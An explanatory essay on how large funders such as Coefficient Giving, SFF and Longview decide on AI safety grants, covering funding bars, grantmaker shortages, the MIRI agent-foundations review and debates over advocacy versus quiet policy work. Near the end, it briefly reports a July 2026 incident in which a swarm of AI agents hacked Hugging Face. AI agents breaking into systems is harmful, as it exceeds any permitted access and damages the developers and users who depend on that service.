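# Why large philanthropies decline to fund particular AI safety organizations

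## How a large funder decides on a grant, and what counts as a refusal

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Some of this work happens inside AI companies, universities and governments. Much of the rest happens in nonprofits that depend on donations, and a handful of funders supply most of the money. A refusal from one of them can decide whether a group grows or closes. Some refusals arrive as a letter, but many are silent, which makes them hard to see. A useful definition of a refusal therefore includes any decision, stated or not, that leaves an organization without a grant it sought or could have used.

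### Who owns the money and who investigates

The largest source of funding is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They started it in 2011 and have given away more than $5 billion through it. The foundation has no staff of its own, Tuna explained in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, the university's center for the study of philanthropy. She and Moskovitz work instead with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded and she chairs. It grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff find organizations, investigate them and recommend grants. Good Ventures supplies the money and makes the final decision on its own grants.

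Coefficient advises other donors too. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Roughly 80% still came from the couple behind Good Ventures. The total covers global health, farm animal welfare and other causes as well as AI.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, staff typically recommend that a grant be made by the Good Ventures Foundation, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, or donor-advised funds at two outside charities. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor recommends grants from it, but the charity has the legal right to refuse. Helen Toner, who was then managing Open Philanthropy's grant process, noted in *Our Grantmaking So Far* (updated March 2017)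 that the organization still wrote of having "made" a grant when the money came from its own donor-advised fund. Readers can't tell from a phrase like "Coefficient funded them" who decided on the grant.

Five other funders matter to AI safety groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds mainly for Jaan Tallinn, one of the founding engineers of Skype. Part-time recommenders, twelve of them in 2026, evaluate the applications. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and also has funds of its own. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit with interests in AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds academic research. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is only now starting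 to fund AI safety.

Manifund, a platform for small and public grants, keeps a running comparison of their size. The figures below come from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as updated November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025: sum of public database entries, so incomplete. 2026: its plan for all catastrophic risks, not AI alone |
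| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 2025: low, since Longview now gives over $75M. 2026: a target from hiring materials it has since removed |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Both from SFF's own totals |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 2025: approximate. 2026: the most it plans to give |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2025: an announced program. 2026: estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2026: estimate |

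Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses from public information and that some money may appear in two rows. Some of the estimates rest on little evidence. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* based its estimate for the OpenAI Foundation on about $130 million in announced grants and a plan to give $1 billion across all causes. By November the foundation had not published a list of those grants.

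Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, Coefficient's 2025 figure is about three times that of the other five combined. The gap is smaller in the plans for 2026, but the money comes from fewer separate donors than those plans make it appear, because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main round in 2026 and accounts for $29 million of the $63 million it recommended.

### The path of a grant, and where it can end

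A grant begins when someone at the funder notices an organization. For years, Open Philanthropy told would-be applicants that it expected to find most opportunities through its own searching and networking, would fund very few unsolicited proposals, and might not answer inquiries. As Toner describes it, a program officer who knows a field well hears about a project from other people in the field, or looks for someone to do a specific piece of work, and then decides whether to pursue the opportunity. A group that the funder's staff and their contacts don't know can go without a grant even though the funder never turned it down.

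Some other funders are even harder to apply to. Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation has no way to apply for funding for AI safety work, that Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals, and that Longview had no open call at the start of November 2026. SFF does take general applications.

Coefficient now runs some open calls of its own. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers training programs, events, media and similar projects. It accepts applications on a rolling basis, and staff expect to make most decisions within three months. They may also pass an application to another team whose program fits it better, and they tell the applicant when they do. The call for AI governance closed on January 25, 2026, which left governance groups with one less way to get a plan read. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*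 explains that staff wanted to spend more of their time looking for gaps in the field themselves.

While the governance call was open, applicants first spent about an hour on an expression of interest. Staff looked mainly at whether the strategy could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk and at the applicant's record and judgment. They aimed to reply within three weeks and in most cases gave no feedback. Applicants who passed this screening spent two to six hours on a longer proposal, then waited to hear whether an investigation would start.

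Some applications to Coefficient failed because of their size, scope or the type of funding they requested, rather than their merit. Coefficient usually starts a new grantee at $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It wrote that smaller projects should ideally go to other funders, though it would still consider projects those funders had rejected. It generally discouraged proposals for new organizations with several broad aims. It also held requests for general support, which an organization can spend as it likes, to a higher standard than requests for a single project, so an established group could be refused general support but still receive a project grant.

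Organizations that staff find themselves are also screened, but differently. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes a stage called "strong interest", in which the investigator writes a short note after a first conversation and needs a manager or other senior colleague to agree before going further. This is meant to avoid asking a group for detailed material unless the grant has a good chance. It also means a senior colleague can stop a proposal based on an early sketch, before the group has made its full case. Not every team uses this stage, and those that do often skip it for renewals.

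A typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Investigating a complex or multi-year commitment usually takes four to six months. The investigator asks what the group plans to do, what could go wrong, and how it would use grants of different sizes.

A funder often answers an application with an amount, and if it pays for half a budget, it has declined the other half. Toner said Open Philanthropy sometimes covered only part of a request for reasons that had little to do with the applicant's quality. It hoped other funders would join in, and partial funding also let it test its belief that the project would go unfunded without its help. A group may therefore receive half of what it asked for because the funder doubted its plans, or only because the funder was using this tactic.

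If the investigator finds the case strong, a fuller write-up goes to a manager and senior leadership. They usually decide within a week or two, without further input from the applicant. How hard they press has varied. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had what it called the 50/40/10 rule for each program officer's grants:

- For at least 50% of the grantmaking, senior staff had to understand the case and agree with it.
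- Up to another 40% could go to grants that senior staff were not sure about but could easily imagine supporting if they knew more.
- The last 10% could meet neither test, subject to some basic checks for risk to Open Philanthropy.

The rule gave program officers room to say yes to grants their superiors doubted, but it didn't help applicants whose own program officer had doubts. An unpersuaded investigator can turn down a grant alone, while approval normally takes at least one more person. So a group can lose a grant because of one employee's view, even if that employee's colleagues disagree. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2024 that even its AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough to recommend, and that they had never settled the question by majority vote.

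The funder then recommends the grant to whoever holds the money. Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5% of the grants its leadership conditionally approved were funded, and that most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request, so a delay at this stage is rarely a refusal. In 2024, the median wait for payment ranged from 22 days for U.S. nonprofits to 76 days for universities abroad.

The 99.5% figure counts only grants that staff chose to send forward, so it doesn't show that donors never refuse. Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures and every other funder his colleagues advised had preferences and restrictions that staff had to work around when they recommended grants. If staff already know that a donor does not want a kind of work, they have little reason to send it forward. Outsiders then can't tell the donor's refusal from a staff member's, or count how often this happens.

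Staff who like a project that does not suit Good Ventures can refer it to another funder. Under the governance call, staff offered strong applications to Good Ventures or to any of more than 20 other philanthropists, if the applicant agreed to share them. Regular partners get vetted recommendations monthly, quarterly or annually and decide for themselves how to fund them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*. Muehlhauser said in 2024 that these other funders declined most of the recommendations they received, but that the recommendations together often led to funding for the intended group.

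A funder can still turn a group down after giving it a first grant. Coefficient's staff check in with most grantees, commonly every six months. Near the end of a grant that is eligible for renewal, they investigate again, paying more attention to what the group has achieved. Some grants are one-off from the start, so the absence of a second grant is not a judgment of the grantee. An exit is a funder's decision to stop supporting a grantee whose funding could have continued. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* explains that the farm animal welfare team often gives an exit grant, which is one more year of money at the same annual level so that the group can adjust, though the team does not guarantee it. A funder can also exit a whole area of work, as Good Ventures did with several areas in 2024, and then even a grantee with excellent results loses its renewal.

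SFF's 2026 round included two more kinds of refusal, both after a favorable judgment. The chief executive of the company that runs SFF's process acknowledged that it had not gone ahead with some applications that its evaluators had recommended for funding. On October 3, days after publishing the results, SFF withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements he had made that it found objectionable. He kept an earlier, faster grant that SFF had already paid.

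### What outsiders can know about the reasons

Public evidence about refusals comes from grant databases, from funders' own statements and from applicants' accounts. Each is partial in its own way.

The databases record only approved grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes a process that starts after approval, when the communications team drafts the text and the investigator checks it. There is no equivalent page for a group that received no grant. A missing entry doesn't necessarily mean a refusal, though. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains that entries usually appear within a few months, that staff withhold a few for reasons such as a grantee's safety, and that the short summaries of most grantees' work stopped in mid-2025. Manifund found no entry for a $160 million grant that Coefficient had announced in July 2026, or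 for a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Longview discloses less by design. It sends its fund reports directly to donors, which leaves it free to support confidential projects, as its staff wrote in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a post about one of its public funds.

Funders' statements are the best evidence of their policies, but weak evidence of why they declined a particular grant. A funder has to keep working with its donors and the people it turns down, so it has good reason to keep its explanations general. Applicants know their own case in detail, but they often get no feedback, and it is more comfortable to believe that a funder feared controversy than that it thought the work was poor. Applicants who still hope for money may also prefer not to speak, so public accounts probably come disproportionately from groups that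 have a grievance and little hope of future funding.

In November 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy's decision not to fund someone does not reveal the reason, and that most of the guesses he had seen or heard were wrong. Very often, he wrote, his colleagues thought a project was good and important but did not think they were the right people to fund it, or they had other priorities that quarter.

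His warning deserves weight because he had inside knowledge of many such decisions and the people guessing did not. But it cannot be checked, and he worked for the organization under discussion. In the same exchange, a commenter asked whether Good Ventures was closed to right-of-center policy work. Muehlhauser replied that the foundation had told his team it did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, though he thought critics had greatly overstated the range of work this excluded. Outsiders had therefore been partly right about a category of work, which is easier to get right than the reason for one organization's refusal. For both kinds of claim, the sections that follow separate what a funder said from what other people infer.

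## The funding bar and the shortage of staff time

A funder with a limited budget turns down projects that its staff believe would do good, because they expect the same money to do more good elsewhere. Its funding bar is the lowest expected impact per dollar at which it will still make a grant. A project that would clear the bar can still get nothing because no one on staff has had time to evaluate it. Every applicant faces both obstacles, so they probably account for more refusals than any controversy does.

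### How the bar works

In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained how the organization would ideally set its funding bar. Staff would estimate the expected value per dollar of every grant, including those they expect to make in later years, and find the weakest one they would otherwise make. They would then fund any proposal with a higher expected value per dollar than that grant.

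Suppose the weakest grant a funder makes would do 10 units of good per $1,000. A project that would do 8 units per $1,000 is worth having, but each $1,000 moved to it from that grant means 2 units less good overall.

Open Philanthropy didn't set its bar this way for AI. Karnofsky had tried the calculation and seen others try it, but the results never persuaded him to change what he would have done using more informal methods. He used a ranking instead. In late 2022, the funders linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, and a fall in Meta's share price had reduced the money available to Open Philanthropy. It paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

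Team leaders then ranked nearly all their grants from the previous 18 months, using rough estimates of impact and much intuition. Karnofsky merged the lists and divided the grants into tiers. To decide how far down the list to fund, he and his colleagues worked out how fast they could spend. With a 5% real return, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year would use it up in roughly 20 years. They chose a cutoff that left room for spending to roughly double before reaching that pace.

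The new rule was to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 grants could go ahead only under certain conditions, one of which was that they didn't take too long to investigate. About 40% of the money from the previous 18 months had gone to grants that met the tier 4 standard, and about 70% to grants in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the past grantmaking would have qualified under the new bar, and he added that the rest had not been bad. A group with the same plans and results as before could lose its renewal because other funders had disappeared and more groups were competing for the remaining money.

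The bar applies to each part of a budget as well as to whole organizations. In the ranking, staff sometimes placed the first $1 million of a grant well above the next $1 million, since extra money usually does less good once a project has the essentials. This gives a funder another reason to pay for only part of a request.

Applicants couldn't see where the funding bar was, because staff defined it by comparison with particular past grants and Karnofsky did not publish the ranking of those grants. Some readers asked him to, and the heads of two nonprofits, Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, said they would be happy for him to publish their tiers. Others objected that people would mistake a ranking of grants for a ranking of organizations.

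Global health grants are easier to compare, because staff can often measure the benefits. Coefficient Giving has set a bar for them of benefits worth roughly 1,000 times the cost. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), the bar for Coefficient as a whole is that each dollar should help people over 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient, adds that AI safety grantmakers work less with numbers and more with rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants.

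That leaves a lot of room for disagreement about grants near the bar. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* that small changes in the bar for their global health budget can rule a grant near it in or out. In AI, both the bar and the estimate are rough, and the estimate depends on which strategies the investigator thinks will reduce the risk.

More money should lower the bar, because the funder can go further down its list of possible grants. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter that nearly every fund had a higher budget for the year, but that money still fell well short of the opportunities across the organization's focus areas.

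### Why new and small groups fall below it

Uncertainty hurts a new group even if the investigator has nothing against it. A sensible investigator who has little evidence about an applicant will assume that it is probably closer to the average applicant than its pitch suggests. One simple way to write this is:

estimate = average + r × (impression − average)

Here r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the investigator can trust the impression. Suppose the bar is 1, the average applicant scores 0.5, and two groups both give an impression of 1.5. One has a long record, so its r is 0.8 and its estimate is 1.3, which clears the bar. The other is new, so its r is 0.3 and its estimate is 0.8, and the funder declines it. These numbers are invented, but the same effect occurs whenever the average applicant is below the bar.

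In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving looked at applicants' records and favored researchers who worked at an established institution or closely with one. Applicants without a record could still succeed, but their project needed to be particularly promising and well defined.

A good counterargument is that a funder that spreads its money over many grants can absorb failures, and a small first grant helps it learn whether a group deserves a larger one. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave a first grant of $250,000 to a side project by some students who wanted to train software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time. Berger cites this as evidence for early bets, and it's a fair example, though he chose a success from many old grants.

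Small groups face a further problem because investigating a $100,000 project can take as many calls and references as investigating a $2 million one. In its governance funding call, Coefficient counted evaluators' time as part of a project's cost, so even a small grant could have a high total cost.

### Too few people to investigate

In a May hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that Coefficient expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants in 2026. He estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer person, he wrote, that money would usually stay in an account for another year. Two months earlier, Berger had hoped that AI giving would rise sharply in 2026 but warned that it might not, because he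 would put longer-term growth first if he had to choose.

Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. He had just left Coefficient's AI governance team after two and a half years, and had spent about a third of his time there on other work, such as advising grantees, hiring and writing strategy memos.

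He also reported that he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar rejected or delayed too long, mostly because there weren't enough staff to evaluate them. This is the clearest first-hand evidence that groups lose grants for lack of staff. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for the information that will let him say no fastest, so that he can spend his time on the strongest proposals. A long wait can also prevent a grant without anyone deciding to reject it. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient recalled a grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organization. Both had other offers, and she thought the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly.

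Sometimes a funder has nobody who can judge a whole type of work. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) admitted that for years nobody at Open Philanthropy had been clearly responsible for efforts to protect AI models from theft, although staff had seen early on that the problem was important. He also thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to spend on technical safety research. He blamed disappointing results from earlier grants and trouble with hiring, including a failed search for a senior outsider to run the program.

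Jake Mendel (2025) wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that if Coefficient wasn't doing something readers wanted, there was a good chance it lacked the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. His technical safety team had three grant investigators in a year when it expected to give over $140 million. The team had tripled in size and its grants had roughly tripled. He and his colleagues thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same.

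If a shortage of good projects had been the main limit, the extra staff should have had to settle for worse ones. Apparently they didn't, which supports Mendel's case, but the team was judging its own grants. The opportunities were also changing. Berger thought more capable AI models had made experimental safety research more productive.

Coefficient closed its governance call, and staff now use some of the freed time to create new organizations. They identify a gap, recruit a founder and help the project get started. Muehlhauser's examples include a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialist outside auditors. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), he had explained that Coefficient and other funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted. Creating a group takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application, so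 existing groups may now wait longer while staff build new ones.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is a good trade. A commenter on the May post noted that the case for hiring depends heavily on how well this kind of grantmaking works, and said they had not seen evidence to justify confidence in it. The public evidence is mostly a few success stories from the people who made the grants.

### How much of the shortage is a choice

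Muehlhauser and Mendel were advertising jobs in their posts, so they had a reason to stress how badly Coefficient needs people. Berger's admissions carry more weight because they reflect poorly on his own organization. Hazell had already left Coefficient, though he was joining another funder and wanted more people to take up the work.

Critics of the May post doubted that the shortage was real. One quoted a rejection email in which Coefficient said it had received over 1,500 applications for the roles. Muehlhauser had already explained that Coefficient doesn't hire people below its standard, partly because managers have little time to train and supervise them, so it often ends a round with fewer hires than it planned. Mendel said his team would probably lower its standard slightly but feared the long-term effects of lowering it a lot, and he conceded that it might be making the wrong tradeoff.

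Another commenter estimated that there were about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker, and asked why that wasn't enough. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and thought it more useful to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could be working in the field if they had funding.

Coefficient's shortage of staff time is partly its own choice. It could hire less experienced people or investigate less thoroughly, but it has decided that the resulting mistakes would do more harm than the delay.

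### What an hour of investigation costs

The shortage of staff time works against small requests. At Muehlhauser's lower figure of $30 million a year, a grantmaker who works about 1,800 hours a year moves roughly $17,000 an hour. If a $100,000 request takes 40 hours to investigate, it uses time in which the same person would on average have moved about $670,000. A $10 million request that takes 40 hours displaces the same amount, but that is only 7% of the grant.

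The 40 hours in this illustration is an assumption. The illustration also overstates the loss, because money that isn't granted this month can still be given later. The loss is the extra good the displaced grants would have done compared with the next-best use of the money. If they would have done 1.5 times as much good per dollar as a grant exactly at the bar, that extra good is worth half of $670,000, or about $330,000. To justify the 40 hours, the $100,000 project would then have to do more than 4.3 times as much good per dollar as a grant at the bar.

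However, a grantmaker who needs to free up 40 hours will drop the least useful work of the year, so the average overstates what is lost. If those hours would have produced only a tenth of the average advantage, the small project would have to beat the bar by only about a third. Cutting the investigation from 40 hours to 4 would have the same effect. Berger wants shorter investigations and approvals for lower-risk grants, and the technical safety team has already changed its approval process to move faster.

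Another solution is to make the grant bigger. Jason Gross, a researcher, asked Mendel for $10,000 to pay for computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and after several conversations gave him and a colleague $1 million to try to found something ambitious. They started Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software does what it should. That much staff time would have been hard to justify for a $10,000 grant, but was reasonable for one of $1 million.

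### Five groups that could have used more money

The same arithmetic raises an awkward question about large, familiar grantees. If Coefficient had more money than its staff could investigate, it could simply give more to groups it already knew. A commenter on the May post, who sometimes evaluates applications for SFF, named five that could absorb an extra $10 million:

- Palisade Research, which studies the dangerous capabilities of AI systems
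- Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety problems
- METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete
- MATS, the training program
- Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI

The commenter thought the money would do good even by Coefficient's own standards, and couldn't see why Coefficient needed more experts when SFF's part-time evaluators could find such groups in a month or two.

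Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but gave four reasons why one that Coefficient rates highly might still be short of money:

- The group wants a wider range of funders, and money from anyone other than Coefficient is harder to find.
- The extra money would do good, but not enough to clear the bar.
- The group has only recently become able to use more, and staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
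- The group is waiting for a renewal or a larger grant, and nobody is free to investigate it soon.

He also suggested that the commenter's information might be out of date, since a group could have just won approval for a large grant.

Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of these five groups, most within the past year. Palisade received $1.68 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Palisade Research General Support*, and then $1.84 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* lists $2.18 million for Apollo in May 2024, after an earlier grant in 2023. Open Philanthropy also recommended $660,000 for research projects in MATS's winter 2024–25 program.

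The question is therefore why Palisade did not get more money, and the funding bar is a plausible answer. An extra $10 million would be more than five times its 2025 grant. The commenter showed at most that the money would do some good, which is a lower standard than the bar.

Lack of staff time explains less here than it does for small applicants, because someone at Coefficient already knows these groups, and even a full 40-hour investigation would be little work for a $10 million grant. A busy team could leave such a grant waiting for months. But if a large gap lasted for years, it would be more likely that staff had looked and didn't think the extra money cleared the bar, or that the group didn't want to depend so heavily on one funder. Muehlhauser's list also leaves out donors' preferences, which Hazell wrote can stop staff from funding work they think is good.

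Nobody outside Coefficient can say which reason applied to which of the five groups. One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF the reasons, which would help other donors too. If Coefficient hasn't had time to look at a group, the lack of a grant is no reason for anyone else to hold back. If its staff have looked and found that the next $10 million falls below their bar, another donor should want to know why before giving it.

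## Disagreement about which strategies reduce AI risk

A funder can't estimate what an AI safety project is worth without some view of how AI will develop and what would make it safer. Two investigators who agree that a team is talented can still reach opposite decisions if one of them thinks its line of work won't produce anything useful. This strategic objection differs from a complaint about a group's tone or associates, which the group could address without changing its plans. Funders often hold both kinds of objection at once, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each affected the decision. Open Philanthropy made this easier to judge than usual in 2016 by writing down the two kinds separately.

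### MIRI and the theory of ideal agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000, when very few people worked on AI risk. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealized agents. Much of this research was about logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to statements that are already settled by logic but would take too long to check. For example, the billionth digit of pi is fixed, but someone who hasn't computed it can still give reasonable odds that it is a 7. MIRI also studied how a system could reason reliably about computations like its own. It hoped that such a theory would help people design advanced AI they could trust.

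Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead and published a long explanation. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, so the review was unusually thorough:

- MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy asked it to favor newer staff, to get a sense of what another hire would add.
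- Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up four of the papers, with two advisers reading each.
- Seven computer science professors and one graduate student provided outside reviews.
- Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety.
- The advisers and the staff who would make the decision then met for a full day.

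Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would do much to reduce AI risk. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

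MIRI had predicted that, even if it had made real progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the work. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction but saw no better way to test the work, apart from the long conversations it was already having. It also noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic of its advisers. The work may look better to people who understand it, or people who like this kind of work may spend longer on it.

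The fifth result, on what MIRI called logical induction, had no outside review in 2016. MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality. A year later, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed it very favorably, and Open Philanthropy gave this as one of two main reasons for a much larger grant. The other was that it had now funded more AI safety groups, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it thought the case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable was now much stronger.

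A research agenda can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. Suppose an agenda would do 50 times as much good per dollar as a grant at the funding bar if it succeeded, and nothing if it failed. With a 5% chance of success, it is worth 2.5 times the bar and the funder should pay for it, but with a 1% chance it is worth only half the bar. These numbers are invented, but sensible people could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 5%, and a review of five papers wouldn't settle the disagreement.

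Open Philanthropy recommended four awards to MIRI between 2016 and 2020:

| Award | Amount | Period | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Strong doubts about the research, but value in MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | The favorable review, and less worry about what a large grant would signal |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Much the same pros and cons as before. A committee set the amount, and Open Philanthropy added money in November |
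| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Again much the same pros and cons, with a committee setting the amount |

The 2019 figure and date match those in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). The 2020 total comes from MIRI (2020), which expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists only $6,243,750 because other funders supplied the rest. The four awards totaled about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that its view of MIRI was similar to before, so its continued support doesn't show that it had been persuaded of the value of agent foundations.

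It is less clear why the grants ended. The grant pages list only approved grants, and Open Philanthropy may not have refused any requests at first. MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025, and still expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024. By then Good Ventures had also stopped funding a wider set of causes. Benjamin Todd included MIRI in that group in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, a post based on his work as an SFF recommender. He separately listed most agent foundations work as something Open Philanthropy had judged to be below its bar. He didn't give Open Philanthropy's reasons, but the 2016 assessment suggests two. The work seemed to have little bearing on deep learning, and it was very hard to evaluate.

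In the ten years since, deep learning has produced the most capable AI systems, which supports the advisers' main assumption. MIRI (2025) told donors that technical research had been its main focus until about 2022, and that it had since turned to warning about the race to build superintelligent AI. This change is consistent with Open Philanthropy's doubts but doesn't prove them right, since even a good research program can have too little time to finish its work. The best evidence that Open Philanthropy had undervalued agent foundations would be a theorem from that field that changed how engineers build or test a real system.

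Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI often communicated in an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way, and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid of being linked to it. It mentioned unprofessional behavior by staff too. But it wrote that it had rejected the larger grant primarily because of its reservations about the research. MIRI would probably have received about the same amount in 2016 if it had been more diplomatic but had produced the same papers.

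### Quiet policy work or public pressure

In 2024, MIRI told supporters that it didn't know how many of the funders who had backed its research in 2019 would also back its new strategy of communications and policy work. A funder can share MIRI's fear of superintelligence but doubt that public warnings are the best use of additional money.

Muehlhauser came close to this position in a post about his personal views. He wrote that, on his own reading of the arguments, everyone would probably die or lose nearly all power if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions. He was less sure after considering other people's opinions. He wanted people who were more certain to argue their case loudly and repeatedly, because he saw lack of political will as the greatest obstacle to action.

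But he thought public argument could have only a limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths and automated little of the economy. He argued that most concrete progress came from dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view. His examples included the international network of government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, AI companies' own safety policies, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He conceded that earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of these people.

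Open Philanthropy's second reason for caution, given in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, was that it was hard to know which policy goals would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. A funder with that worry has good reason to pay for research before funding a group that campaigns for a pause, because such a group has already decided that slowing down is safer.

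Jason Green-Lowe, who directed an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, thought the research had gone far enough. He estimated that U.S. AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he described eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to lawmakers. He argued that a few researchers can make many advocates more effective, but that research can't replace the people needed to get a proposal through Congress.

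His ratio shows that advocacy is the smaller field, but not that another advocate would achieve more than another researcher. That depends on whether lawmakers would listen and whether a clumsy campaign would put them off. Muehlhauser's list has a similar weakness. Quiet experts may have written the policies, but officials may have wanted them only because other people had made them worry about AI. Companies can also weaken or drop their own safety policies, so those policies are a poor example for anyone who wants binding rules.

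The best test would compare the outcomes of similar policy proposals with and without organized public support. Interviews with the officials who made the decisions would help separate a campaign's effect from that of expert advice. Even clear evidence that a campaign changed a law would not show that the law made anyone safer.

Some apparent disagreements over strategy are about who should speak to policymakers. Another critic, writing on a rationalist forum, claimed that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to them. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy thought the people involved were too inexperienced and could do damage. He thought it had made poor tradeoffs, but said that some of its interventions might have prevented harm and that they had become less severe over time. He named no cases, so others cannot check his claim.

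Later events have weakened one of Muehlhauser's premises. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside groups to analyze the breach. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger says philanthropy should build this kind of technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate. An advocate could instead conclude from the breach that campaigns should grow now, while the public has a concrete reason to listen.

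Coefficient Giving does fund advocacy. It described a portfolio that includes U.S. and international policy research and advocacy in a job advertisement on Jobera, and wrote that its AI governance team had moved over $140 million in 2025. In early 2026 it was also seeking a grantmaker to build up communications work in the field, according to Jobright's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*. A separate U.S. AI policy team now wants to build institutions and lasting coalitions across party lines. Each new grantmaker should expect to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*.

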